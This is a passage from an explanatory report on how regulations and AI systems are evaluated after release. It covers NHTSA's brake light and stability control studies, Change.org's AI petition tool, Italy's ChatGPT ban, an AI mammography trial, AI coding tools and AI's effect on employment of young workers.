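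In an earlier comparison, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson also found that regulators overestimated costs more often than they underestimated them. Of the 25 environmental and workplace safety rules reviewed, forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 and too low for six. Often the rule had reduced pollution by less than the agency expected, which suggests that the benefits were also smaller. In the version published in 2000, they attributed these errors to uncertain baselines and incomplete compliance, which reduces both spending and cleanup. They also found that unforeseen innovation had lowered costs, especially under rules that use economic incentives. However, the two rules with tradable permits or credits in Morgenstern's later collection both cost more than forecast.

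Newer work has not settled how accurate regulators' forecasts are. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed studies of 13 significant EPA rules. Most of the studies examined how firms had complied, and only a few provided evidence about a rule's total cost.

Even less is known about whether rules were worth their cost. In 2011 the White House budget office cited a review of 61 rules that had found no bias in forecasts of benefit-cost ratios. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, checked the underlying studies and found only five rules with measurements of both costs and a reasonable proxy for benefits, all from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For pesticide bans, the studies typically gave a cost per acre, which doesn't show whether anyone's health improved.

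### Why forecasts and outcomes are hard to compare

The measured outcome of a regulation is itself an estimate, because it depends on what would have happened without the regulation. In 1997 the EPA estimated that clean air programmes had produced about $22 trillion in benefits over 20 years, at a cost of $523 billion. In its scenario without the programmes, six American metropolitan areas would have had worse air than Bombay. Lutter calls this scenario dubious. The agency also credited the programmes with improvements that had other causes, such as factory closures in the recession of the early 1980s.

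A comparison group makes the counterfactual more believable. One of Morgenstern's nine cases, also by Lutter, concerns a rule requiring egg farmers to control a type of Salmonella that occurs almost exclusively in eggs. Lutter used difference-in-differences to compare illnesses from this type with illnesses from other types, which are common in poultry but not in eggs, and detected no effect of the rule. Morgenstern classifies the forecast as an overestimate, though failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there was none.

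Firms also adapt, sometimes before a rule takes effect. In at least one case, the EPA overlooked reductions that companies had already made because of state requirements or voluntary federal programmes. An outdated baseline like this inflates the forecasts of both costs and benefits, since the agency counts reductions that have already happened. After a rule takes effect, unregulated firms that compete with regulated ones may also change their behaviour, which makes them a poor control group. Evaluators can use plants in other industries for comparison, but those may follow different trends for unrelated reasons.

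An agency may change a rule after forecasting its cost. The renewable fuel standard required set quantities of biofuel, and companies could trade credits to meet it. Researchers used the price of these credits as an upper limit on the rule's cost. In 2013 and 2014 the price exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%, partly because of speculation. The price fell after the agency announced it would reduce the required quantities. An evaluator who looked only at the later prices would be comparing the forecast for the original rule with the cost of a looser one.

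Researchers do not choose which rules to study at random. Academics may prefer rules likely to yield a publishable finding, and they need rules with usable data. Morgenstern's project was meant to avoid this by studying whole classes of rules, such as all the standards for toxic air pollutants issued under one section of the law. Missing data made that impossible, so the organizers chose most of the cases from researchers' proposals. This could make regulators' forecasts look worse than they are, because surprising failures attract attention, or better, because an agency may forecast more accurately where it has good data. Morgenstern recommends drawing future cases at random from all major rules.

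### From forecast to result: the third brake light

NHTSA's brake light rule shows how far off a careful forecast can be. In 1983 the agency ordered carmakers to add a third brake light, mounted high in the centre, to all new cars from the 1986 model year. It had good evidence from three trials with taxis and company cars, in which vehicles with the extra light had 34% to 36% fewer rear impacts than similar vehicles without it. NHTSA rounded this down to 33% for its forecast.

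The agency published an evaluation plan with the rule and then measured the effect repeatedly. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998) gives the most complete estimate, based on police records from eight states.

| Estimate | Reduction in rear impacts |
|---|---|
| Forecast in 1983 | 33% |
| First evaluation, summer 1986 | 15% |
| Second evaluation, 1987 | 11.3% |
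| Kahane and Hertz, 1987 | 8.5% |
| Kahane and Hertz, 1989–95 | 4.3% |

Farmer (1996), in *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps*, used insurance claims and found a 5% reduction for 1986–91, so the low figure doesn't depend on police records or the agency's own staff.

Part of the decline comes from correcting earlier mistakes. As cars age, rear impacts make up a smaller share of their crashes, perhaps because the cars pass to younger drivers or to areas with less traffic. In Florida in 1987, 1986 models appeared to have 7% fewer rear impacts than 1985 models, but 20% more than 1980 models. The light can't have caused both differences. Kahane and Hertz estimated the effect of age separately and removed it. The second evaluation had also adjusted for age, but it adjusted too much for nearly new cars and so overstated the light's benefit.

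The effect itself also shrank, by about half between 1987 and 1989 according to the new estimates. Drivers may have paid less attention to the lights as they became common. If so, no trial with a few thousand cars could have revealed the long-term effect, even with a well-chosen control group. A trial of an AI product among its first users could mislead for the same reason.

The light also cost $13.60 per vehicle in 1994 dollars, almost a third more than the top of the forecast range. Even so, Kahane and Hertz estimated that once all cars and light trucks had the light, it would prevent $655 million in property damage a year, more than three times its annual cost of about $206 million.

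NHTSA's forecast of the total damage prevented was close to the later estimate, even though the agency overestimated the light's effect eightfold. It predicted $434 million a year, or roughly $670 million in 1994 dollars if the figure was in 1982 dollars, like the cost forecast. The later estimate includes light trucks, so the two aren't exactly comparable. The agency's cautious assumptions about the number of crashes and the damage in each, along with its assumption of no benefit on rural roads, offset the overestimate. If only the totals were compared, the forecast would count as accurate under Morgenstern's 25% test.

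### How NHTSA estimates lives saved

Unlike the brake light, which had little or no effect on fatal crashes, electronic stability control (ESC) prevents many of them. It automatically brakes individual wheels when a driver starts to lose control. NHTSA required it on all new cars and light trucks from the 2012 model year, after a three-year phase-in. In *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, Kahane (2014) estimated ESC's effect from the federal database of fatal crashes.

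Kahane took 59 car models that had gained electronic stability control (ESC) and compared up to three model years before the change with up to three after. The vehicles without ESC are the control group. Keeping the years close together limits other differences between the two groups. For rollovers, Kahane dropped one car model and 19 light truck models that had gained rollover curtain airbags at the same time as ESC. Including them would have credited ESC with lives that the airbags saved.

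*Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control* (Sivinski, 2011) compares rollovers with a control set of crashes that ESC could hardly have prevented, such as those in which the vehicle was parked, was struck from behind, or had a driver who was not at fault on a dry road. Counting only rollovers before and after the switch would be misleading, because a model's sales and mileage also change. If ESC made no difference, the ratio of rollovers to control crashes should stay the same.

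| Fatal crashes of 58 car models | Control crashes | Rollovers |
|---|---|---|
| Without ESC | 1,437 | 353 |
| With ESC | 986 | 98 |

Cars without ESC had 353 rollovers and 1,437 control crashes. At the same ratio, the cars with ESC, which had 986 control crashes, would have had about 242 rollovers (986 × 353/1,437). They had 98, a reduction of 59.5% (95% confidence interval 49% to 68%). The raw count fell by 72%, which exaggerates the effect because the cars with ESC had less exposure to crashes of any kind. The method works like difference-in-differences, but with ratios instead of subtraction.

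The method fails if ESC also prevents control crashes. Sivinski tested this on a national sample of police-reported crashes by leaving out the most doubtful group, drivers not at fault on dry roads, and got almost identical results. Vehicle age is another possible source of error. Older cars have proportionately more single-vehicle crashes, so comparing them with newer cars could make ESC look more effective than it is. The narrow range of model years reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

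The last step converts the percentage into lives. Let F be the number of people who died in cars with ESC, and E the share of deaths that ESC prevents. Without ESC, F/(1 − E) people would have died, so

lives saved = F/(1 − E) − F = F × E/(1 − E)

NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) applies this to single-vehicle crashes, except those that began when the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or animal. In 2015, 1,411 people died in such crashes in cars with standard ESC. Kahane's estimate of E for these crashes was 37.8%, which gives 857 lives saved. A separate calculation for light trucks brings the total to 1,949.

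The result is sensitive to E, the estimated effectiveness of ESC. Kahane's confidence interval for cars runs from 29.8% to 44.8%, which corresponds to roughly 600 to 1,150 lives saved. With the 55% that NHTSA estimated in 2011 from less data, the same 1,411 deaths would correspond to about 1,725 lives saved, twice the published number. The agency also assumes that ESC reduces deaths by the same percentage as fatal crashes. On the other hand, it leaves out any lives saved in multi-vehicle crashes, and it leaves out cars with optional ESC because it can't tell which of them had it.

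Electronic stability control saved these lives, but the rule requiring it may not have, because many carmakers had made it standard on some models before NHTSA issued the rule in 2007.

### What NHTSA has that other agencies lack

Lutter counted 92 NHTSA evaluations since 1973. In 2012 the EPA had one under way, which examined the costs of five rules but not their benefits. The EPA's list of savings from "retrospective review" included about $280 million to $300 million from reconsidering a proposal that was not yet a rule.

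NHTSA's first advantage is its crash records, which cover every fatal crash in the country and include police files from many states. Still, it could use only eight of 17 state files for the brake light study, mostly because the others didn't record where a car had been hit. Its second advantage is that safety equipment starts with a particular model year, so older cars on the same roads provide a control group. Air pollution rules rarely leave a control group. Analysts usually have to model how lower emissions change the air and then how cleaner air changes people's health, and each step adds uncertainty.

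Measuring costs is easier for NHTSA too. Its contractors take vehicles apart, weigh the components and work out what each one costs to make, so they don't have to ask manufacturers, who might exaggerate, or wait for permission to conduct a survey. This method works well for a part such as a lamp, but it would be much harder to use for a rule that changes how a whole factory operates.

The EPA's lack of data and control groups, which Lutter considers an important barrier, can sometimes be overcome. Several of Morgenstern's case studies used a public register of toxic releases to find comparison groups for EPA rules. One used paper mills that the rules didn't cover, and found that chloroform releases had fallen almost exactly as forecast, while releases of benzene and similar compounds had fallen by about half the forecast amount. Such studies measure pollution, not illness, but the EPA could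 have done them itself.

The law gives the EPA less reason to evaluate its rules after the fact. The agency cannot consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, and it can revise drinking water standards only if they protect health at least as well as before. Finding that such a standard was too expensive would therefore be of little use. But pesticide law requires the EPA to weigh costs against benefits, and Lutter found no established practice of careful evaluation there either.

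NHTSA also has a permanent evaluation staff that still publishes. Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, estimated that ESC reduced single-vehicle rollovers of all severities by 47.7% (interval 16% to 67%). Political leaders with limited time in office get more use from analyses of new rules than from evaluations of existing ones, so a separate unit probably helps protect NHTSA's evaluations when money is short. However, a comparison of two agencies can't separate the unit's effect from the effect of better data.

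Even NHTSA's evaluations of its rules are rarely complete. Each of the 17 it produced between 2005 and 2011 appears to have measured either costs or effectiveness, but not both. Analysts at NHTSA and the White House budget office told Lutter that they found it hard to identify the evaluations' effect on policy, because the agency also draws on crash tests and engineering studies.

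## Comparing users and places with and without an AI system

AI systems rarely have a ready-made control group like NHTSA's older cars. Companies sometimes create one by releasing a tool in some countries before others, and governments create one when they temporarily block a product. Otherwise, evaluators have to use older data or people who chose not to use the product as a comparison.

### Difference-in-differences

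Suppose a petition website gives its Canadian users an AI writing tool in October but makes its Australian users wait until the new year. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Average petition length in words | Before October | October to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, with the tool from October | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Australia, without the tool | 90 | 100 | +10 |

If T is the average outcome in the group that got the tool and C the average in the control group, the difference-in-differences estimate is

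(T after − T before) − (C after − C before)

which here is 50 − 10 = 40 words. Canada's 50 extra words combine the tool's effect with any change that would have happened anyway. Subtracting Australia's 10 words removes this background change only if Canadian petitions would also have grown by 10 words without the tool. This is the parallel-trends assumption. In the notation of potential outcomes, where Y(0) is the outcome without the tool and D = 1 marks the group that got it, the assumption is

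E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | D = 1] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | D = 0]

The two countries need not start at the same level, so it doesn't matter that Canadians wrote longer petitions to begin with. But any difference between the countries' background trends becomes part of the estimate. If Canadian petitions would have grown by 30 words without the tool, its true effect would be 20 words, half the estimate of 40.

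Researchers can't test the assumption directly, because they can't observe what would have happened in Canada after October without the tool. Instead, they check whether the groups moved in parallel before the release, usually by estimating how the gap between them in each week differs from the gap in a baseline week. If they did, the estimates for the weeks before the release should be close to zero. Passing this check supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because something else may happen in only one of the countries just as the tool is released, and weekly data may be too noisy to reveal a slow drift.

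Trends can also be parallel on one scale but not on another. If petitions in both countries would have grown by 20% without the tool, Canada's would have gained 20 words and Australia's 18. This two-word gap is small because the countries start at similar levels, but the gap can be large when one group starts several times higher than the other. Evaluators then often compare percentage changes, much as NHTSA did with its ratios of rollovers to control crashes.

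### An AI writing tool on Change.org

In 2023, Change.org, the largest online petition site, introduced a tool built on an OpenAI model that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The company launched it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. For *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions and compared the three early countries with Australia between October 2 and December 15, 2023. Petitions in the four countries had followed similar trends before the tool arrived.

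| Outcome | Estimated effect of access | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | +53.6 words | 47.1 to 60.2 |
| Median reading level | +1.5 school grades | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | −2.5 percentage points | −6.4 to 1.3 |

The median petition had been 110 words long, so access to the tool lengthened it by about half. The interval is narrow, and the effect lasted all eleven weeks. The estimate covers everyone with access, whether or not they used the tool, because outsiders can't see who clicked the button. Corpus and colleagues used a text classifier to estimate that AI had written over half of the petitions by people with access, so the effect on petitions drafted with the tool was probably larger.

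The longer petitions also seemed better, since independent raters found petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive. But that comparison was between older and newer petitions, without a control group.

To measure similarity, the researchers used a language model to turn each petition into a list of numbers representing its content. They then averaged the similarity of all pairs of petitions posted in the same country and week, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rose by 23% from 0.240, so petitions clearly became more alike, but the figure doesn't measure whether readers noticed or minded. The researchers added this analysis after registering their study plan, whereas they had chosen the comment measure in advance.

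Only about 35% of petitions ever received a comment, so the interval for the tool's effect on comments runs from a relative drop of roughly 18% to a rise of roughly 4%. This makes a large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the tool had no effect or that it did harm. The estimate also depends on the baseline. In most weeks, the share of petitions with a comment was about five points lower than in the single week before Change.org began testing the tool. The drop was 2.5 points when the baseline was the whole earlier period of 65 weeks.

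A comment is also only an early sign of success. Petitioners want a council or company to change something, and the site has no reliable record of whether that happens. They declared victory on just 1.4% of the collected petitions, including some with no signatures.

Corpus and colleagues suggest that more persuasive petitions might fail to attract more support because the drafts lack personal or local detail, because readers suspect AI, or because people who put less effort into a petition also do less to share it. Petitions may also compete for the same readers, in which case none gains an advantage if all become more persuasive. A comparison of countries would capture the effect of this competition, while a trial that gave the tool to a few randomly chosen users might show that it worked very well for them.

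The study followed 4,611 people who wrote two petitions at least six months apart. Among those who had the tool only for their second petition, the share of petitions that received a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, a 25% drop in the odds. The researchers see this as further evidence that access was associated with worse outcomes. But the odds also fell by 17% among people who never had the tool, and by 34% among people who had it for both petitions. The intervals for the three groups overlap widely, so most of the decline may have occurred because second petitions generally do worse than first ones.

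The main weakness of the country comparison is that it relies on a single control country. Australia held a national referendum in October 2023, for example, and if this changed how Australians responded to petitions, the estimates of the tool's effect would include that change. The comparison also skips the six months when Change.org tested the tool on some of its users, so the trends have to stay parallel across that gap.

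### When no single control group fits

Synthetic control replaces the single control country with a weighted mix of several. The evaluator chooses weights, none negative and all adding up to one, so that the mix tracks the treated country as closely as possible before the release. If wⱼ is the weight on untreated country j, the estimated effect in week t is

Y(treated, t) − Σ wⱼ Y(j, t)

The mix can follow the treated country well even if no single country in it does. Corpus and colleagues had rejected New Zealand and India as control countries because their earlier trends were too different, but used both in a synthetic control, which gave results consistent with the main analysis. Evaluators usually add a placebo test, in which they repeat the analysis as if each untreated country had received the tool. If many of these placebo releases seem to have an effect as large as the real one, the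 real estimate deserves little confidence.

The method needs a long record from before the release and several places that the release did not reach. When a company launches a model worldwide on one day, there may be no such places. An interrupted time series does without them. It fits a trend to the period before the release and asks whether the outcome departs from it afterwards:

Y(t) = a + b·t + c·A(t) + d·(t − t₀)·A(t) + error

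Here t₀ is the release date, and A(t) is 0 before it and 1 after it. The coefficient c measures an immediate jump, and d measures a change in slope. The counterfactual is the old trend, a + b·t, continued past the release.

Corpus and colleagues used a more elaborate forecast of this type to test whether the tool had brought more people to Change.org. They couldn't use difference-in-differences because the number of petition writers had followed different trends across countries. The actual number of writers was 354 below the forecast, with an interval from 2,167 below to 1,263 above, so they found no sign of an influx.

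A forecast like this fails if anything else changes at about the same time. Applied to the Vanderbilt psychosis cases, it would attribute the whole increase to GPT-4o's release. The method also works best for sudden changes, but people take up a new chatbot over months, and a gradual effect is hard to tell apart from a change in the trend that would have happened anyway.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

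Evaluators can also learn from a system's removal. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority blocked it over privacy concerns. OpenAI restored access on April 28. People tend to adopt a tool when they have a lot of work to do, which often distorts comparisons between users and non-users. The ban avoids this problem because few Italians are likely to have planned for it.

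Economists studied the ban mainly through GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Three analyses of its records reached different conclusions. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported a sharp but brief fall in output. They replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and finds no overall fall. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period and found a moderate fall.

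| Analysis | Control countries | Period after the ban began | Output | Less experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | Two working days | Software releases down about 50%, total activity unchanged | Fall mainly among older accounts |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days | No clear change | About 10% more likely to be active for two days |
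| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Four weeks | Down 6.4% | Down 15.2% |

The 50% fall deserves little weight. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, it was the only clear change across four measures, and it corresponds to about one percentage point in the chance of publishing a release on a given day.

The two studies also disagree about inexperienced programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing novices down, while Bonabi and colleagues conclude that novices had come to depend on it. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other study's short window, which ended before Easter. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own estimate for the ban's first week, the same week that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined, is a fall of 7.9% across all users. The studies also differ in what they measure and whom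 they call "less experienced". One records whether a user was active on a given day, and its less experienced users are those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, about half the sample. The other counts each user's contributions, and its less experienced users are those with the newest quarter of accounts.

The 6.4% estimate is somewhat fragile because it depends on the baseline period. Relative to France and Portugal, Italian activity was about 6% higher eight weeks before the ban than in the final week before it. None of the weekly differences before the ban is statistically significant, so the study passes the usual check for parallel trends. But if we average its weekly estimates, output during the ban was 6.4% below the full eight-week baseline and only about 4% below the last four weeks of it.

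Bonabi and colleagues also found that programmers reviewed and discussed each other's code 9.6% more after the ban than before it, with no clear change during the ban. They count the increase as a benefit of ChatGPT, which is hard to accept because Italians had access to ChatGPT both before and after the ban.

Many Italians probably kept using ChatGPT or something like it. In 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky used a synthetic control to show that Italians quickly turned to tools for getting around the block, such as virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by studying only the first week, when they assumed few people had found a way around the block, but use of these tools rose within days. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, also stayed available. Output fell by 5.2% in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5%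 in others. A smaller fall in the supported languages is what one would expect if some programmers had switched to Copilot, but the difference is within the margin of error.

The two teams also disagree about which rival chatbots Italians could use during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky say Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say both arrived in Europe later. If programmers found substitutes, the ban's effect is smaller than the effect of having no AI assistance.

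Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies and so were responding to the same business news. The analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the country's ban on ChatGPT. The drop was larger among those whose earlier reports looked AI-written, which makes the loss of ChatGPT a more plausible cause than a general slowdown in Italy.

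Such a slowdown could bias the GitHub studies more, because they cover tens of thousands of users but only one ban in one country. Anything else that affected Italian programmers that April would look like an effect of losing ChatGPT. The effect of losing a tool for four weeks is also not simply the opposite of the effect of gaining it. People who expect it back can postpone some tasks, and those who are used to it may do worse for a while than if they had never had it.

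### What randomisation adds

If chance decides who gets a system, the two groups would on average have had the same outcomes without it:

E[Y(0) | D = 1] = E[Y(0) | D = 0]

The evaluator can then compare the groups directly, without assuming anything about trends. Chance may still put more high-risk people in one group, but the confidence interval accounts for how large such differences are likely to be.

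The largest randomised test of an AI system in routine use among those discussed here took place in Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the main results in The Lancet in January 2026. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

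*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), reports that earlier analyses of the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and a 44% lower reading workload with AI. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused illness. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

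| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they did. The trial did not show that AI reading prevents interval cancers, and even with almost 106,000 women, there were only about 175 such cancers to compare. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, so it can't establish whether AI screening saves lives.

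Without random assignment, the cases handled with AI can differ from those handled without it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in Germany whose radiologists decided case by case whether to use AI. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it. But they had used AI more often for scans that the software classified as normal, so the AI group contained easier cases. Adjusting for this and for differences between radiologists changed the rates to 6.7 and 5.7, which raised the advantage of AI from about 7% to 17.6%.

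The adjustment was possible because the software had also scored the scans in the control group, without showing the radiologists its results. Evaluators of a chatbot rarely have such detailed data on the people who didn't use it. If someone's reason for using the chatbot, such as a worsening mental state, is missing from the data, no adjustment can remove its influence. Randomisation balances even unrecorded differences between the groups, on average.

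### Why a chatbot is harder to test

Mammography software does one job, and hospitals control who uses it, so the women in the Swedish control group could not have a rival program read their scans. Researchers could also compare the software with an established alternative, using an outcome that doctors agreed mattered. A general chatbot has none of these advantages. People use it for homework, medical advice and company, and measuring its effect on one of these activities reveals little about the others. Anyone in the control group can open another chatbot, and the harms that worry people most may be rare or take months to develop.

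Researchers can still test a chatbot on one task at a time. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so an evaluator who had tested only the model would have predicted a large improvement. The trial did not measure what happened to patients.

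### Holdout groups

Companies that run chatbots are in the best position to randomise. When a company introduces a new model, it can keep a small random share of users on the old one for several months. This holdout group shows what would have happened to similar users without the change. An A/B test works the same way but usually comes before the full launch, when the company is choosing between versions. Neither requires new technology, since the company already decides which version each account receives.

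Outsiders seldom get to use such tests. Change.org tested its tool on some users for 26 weeks before the full launch, which could have provided a better comparison than the one with Australia. Corpus and colleagues had to discard the data from those weeks because they couldn't tell which users had the tool, or how many. Changes in the style of petitions during the test suggest that the company was also experimenting with the instructions it gave the AI model.

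Fears about trade secrets and lawsuits discourage companies from sharing holdout results, just as they discourage sharing other information. Companies also run many tests only to make a decision and never write them up. If they publish only the favorable results, the public record could be more misleading than if they published nothing.

Some holdouts would not be useful even if their results were published, because a company can easily measure how long users chat and whether they renew a subscription, but doesn't know whether they lost a job or went to hospital. Withholding a new version from some users also becomes hard to justify if it fixes a known danger. The company might instead release the fix over a few weeks and randomise the order in which users receive it.

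### More code, few more releases

Estimates of AI's effect can depend heavily on which stage of the work an evaluator measures. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who used three kinds of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. The study combined public records with confidential Microsoft data on who used the company's tools.

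| Stage of work | Output with all three kinds of tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for people to use) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. An evaluator who measured only commits would conclude that AI had nearly tripled developers' output. Before a release, someone still has to review the code, combine it with the rest of the project and decide that it is ready, and writing code faster does little to speed up these steps.

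Demirer and colleagues describe this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Let θ be the weight of the previous stage's output and σ the ease with which it can replace human effort. If σ is below 1, then even an unlimited supply of code can multiply the next stage's output by at most

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The researchers estimate σ at 0.25. With θ set to one half for illustration, the limit is about 1.26, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only about 26%. The estimate of σ comes from the same pattern the model is meant to explain, so it isn't independent proof that human review is the bottleneck. The estimate would also change if AI took over more of the reviewing.

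Releases are not the final outcome either, since people may ignore them. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are poor or people need longer to discover them.

The percentages for developers are averages of each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 300. The effects were larger for less active developers, so total output grew by a smaller percentage than the average. The 180% also combines estimates for the different kinds of tools.

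Developers may also adopt a tool because they are about to start a big project. To limit this bias, the researchers matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active and had submitted code for review on the matching date a year earlier. When they applied the same method to coding tools without AI, they found very small effects, which suggests that the timing of adoption explains little of the increase. Timing could still play a role, because an autonomous coding agent may attract people with more ambitious plans than an ordinary tool does.

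*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in Science, gives a very different estimate. It used a classifier to detect AI-written code by about 160,000 developers, and it attributes a rise of just 3.6% in quarterly code contributions to AI. Either figure could be reported as AI's effect on programming, but they aren't directly comparable, because the earlier estimate concerns developers who adopted particular tools, including recent agents, while this one concerns the spread of AI-written code among developers generally.

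### What these comparisons miss

A comparison with non-users can exaggerate a system's benefit if the system also harms the non-users. Suppose an AI tool helps 1,000 job applicants get 50 more interviews, all of which would otherwise have gone to 1,000 applicants without it. Because the users gain 50 interviews and the non-users lose 50, the comparison shows a difference of 100, although the total number of interviews hasn't changed. Randomly assigning the tool would not fix this, because the control group would still lose interviews to the users.

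Comparing whole places includes more of these effects, but only if they stay within the place, and online effects often spread further. Bonabi and colleagues cite research showing that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, after ChatGPT appeared. Programmers in every country use the answers there, including those who have never used a chatbot. A comparison of Italy with France would miss this loss because it affects both.

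Rival products distort comparisons in the other direction. If people in the control group use a different AI tool, the estimate measures only the advantage of one tool over another. Corpus and colleagues argue that outside chatbots did not bias their results because Australians and the other petitioners had used them at similar rates beforehand. Even so, they estimated what Change.org's built-in tool added when ChatGPT was already available. Demirer and colleagues took their control group from a year earlier, partly because current non-adopters might be using AI undetected. That reduces the contamination, but the comparison then includes anything else that changed on GitHub during the year.

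A long study can outlast the model it evaluates. The Swedish trial tested version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), and its main results appeared almost five years after the first woman joined. Few chatbot models stay in use that long. The developers who adopted Claude Code during 2025 started with one of several successive models, so their average result doesn't measure the effect of any single model. An evaluator can estimate each version's effect separately only with enough users on each version and a record of which one each user had.

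Short studies miss slow changes. Eleven weeks of petitions, for example, can't show whether people gradually lose interest in a site full of similar appeals. Even a long study can miss a change that affects the whole economy. If AI reduces the demand for programmers everywhere, the fall appears in both groups and difference-in-differences subtracts it out. Gains for individual workers also tend to be smaller outside controlled conditions. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) puts them at 20% to 60% in controlled trials, 15% to 30% in field experiments and generally less in natural experiments, while the economic effects measured in Denmark were below 1%.

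## Employment records and the dispute over AI's effect on young workers

Employment of young Americans has fallen in occupations such as software development and customer support since late 2022, and economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused. ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once, so no country or industry is an obvious control group. Some researchers therefore compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Others compare firms that have adopted chatbots with firms that haven't. The two approaches have led to different conclusions.

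### The American payroll study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP, which also supports their research lab at Stanford. They first released the paper in August 2025 and revised it a year later. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees.

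The records give each worker's age and occupation but don't show whether anyone uses AI. The economists therefore gave each occupation an exposure score, which Eloundou and colleagues had published in 2024. For each task in an occupation, GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering its quality. The score is

exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 is the share of tasks for which the model alone would be enough, and E2 is the share that would also need additional software. A high score means that AI could speed up much of the work. It doesn't mean that employers use AI, or that they need fewer people when they do.

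Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had it grown by 10% everywhere, every 100 young workers in exposed occupations would have become 110, but there were only 89. The shortfall is

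1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. A simple slump in these occupations is therefore a less likely explanation, since it should also have affected older workers.

About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, so the figure is not the share of jobs that AI destroyed. Some of that growth may consist of young people who would otherwise have become programmers. Each of them widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed group and raising it in the comparison group. Total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%.

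The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures among young workers also fell, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. Base pay hardly diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

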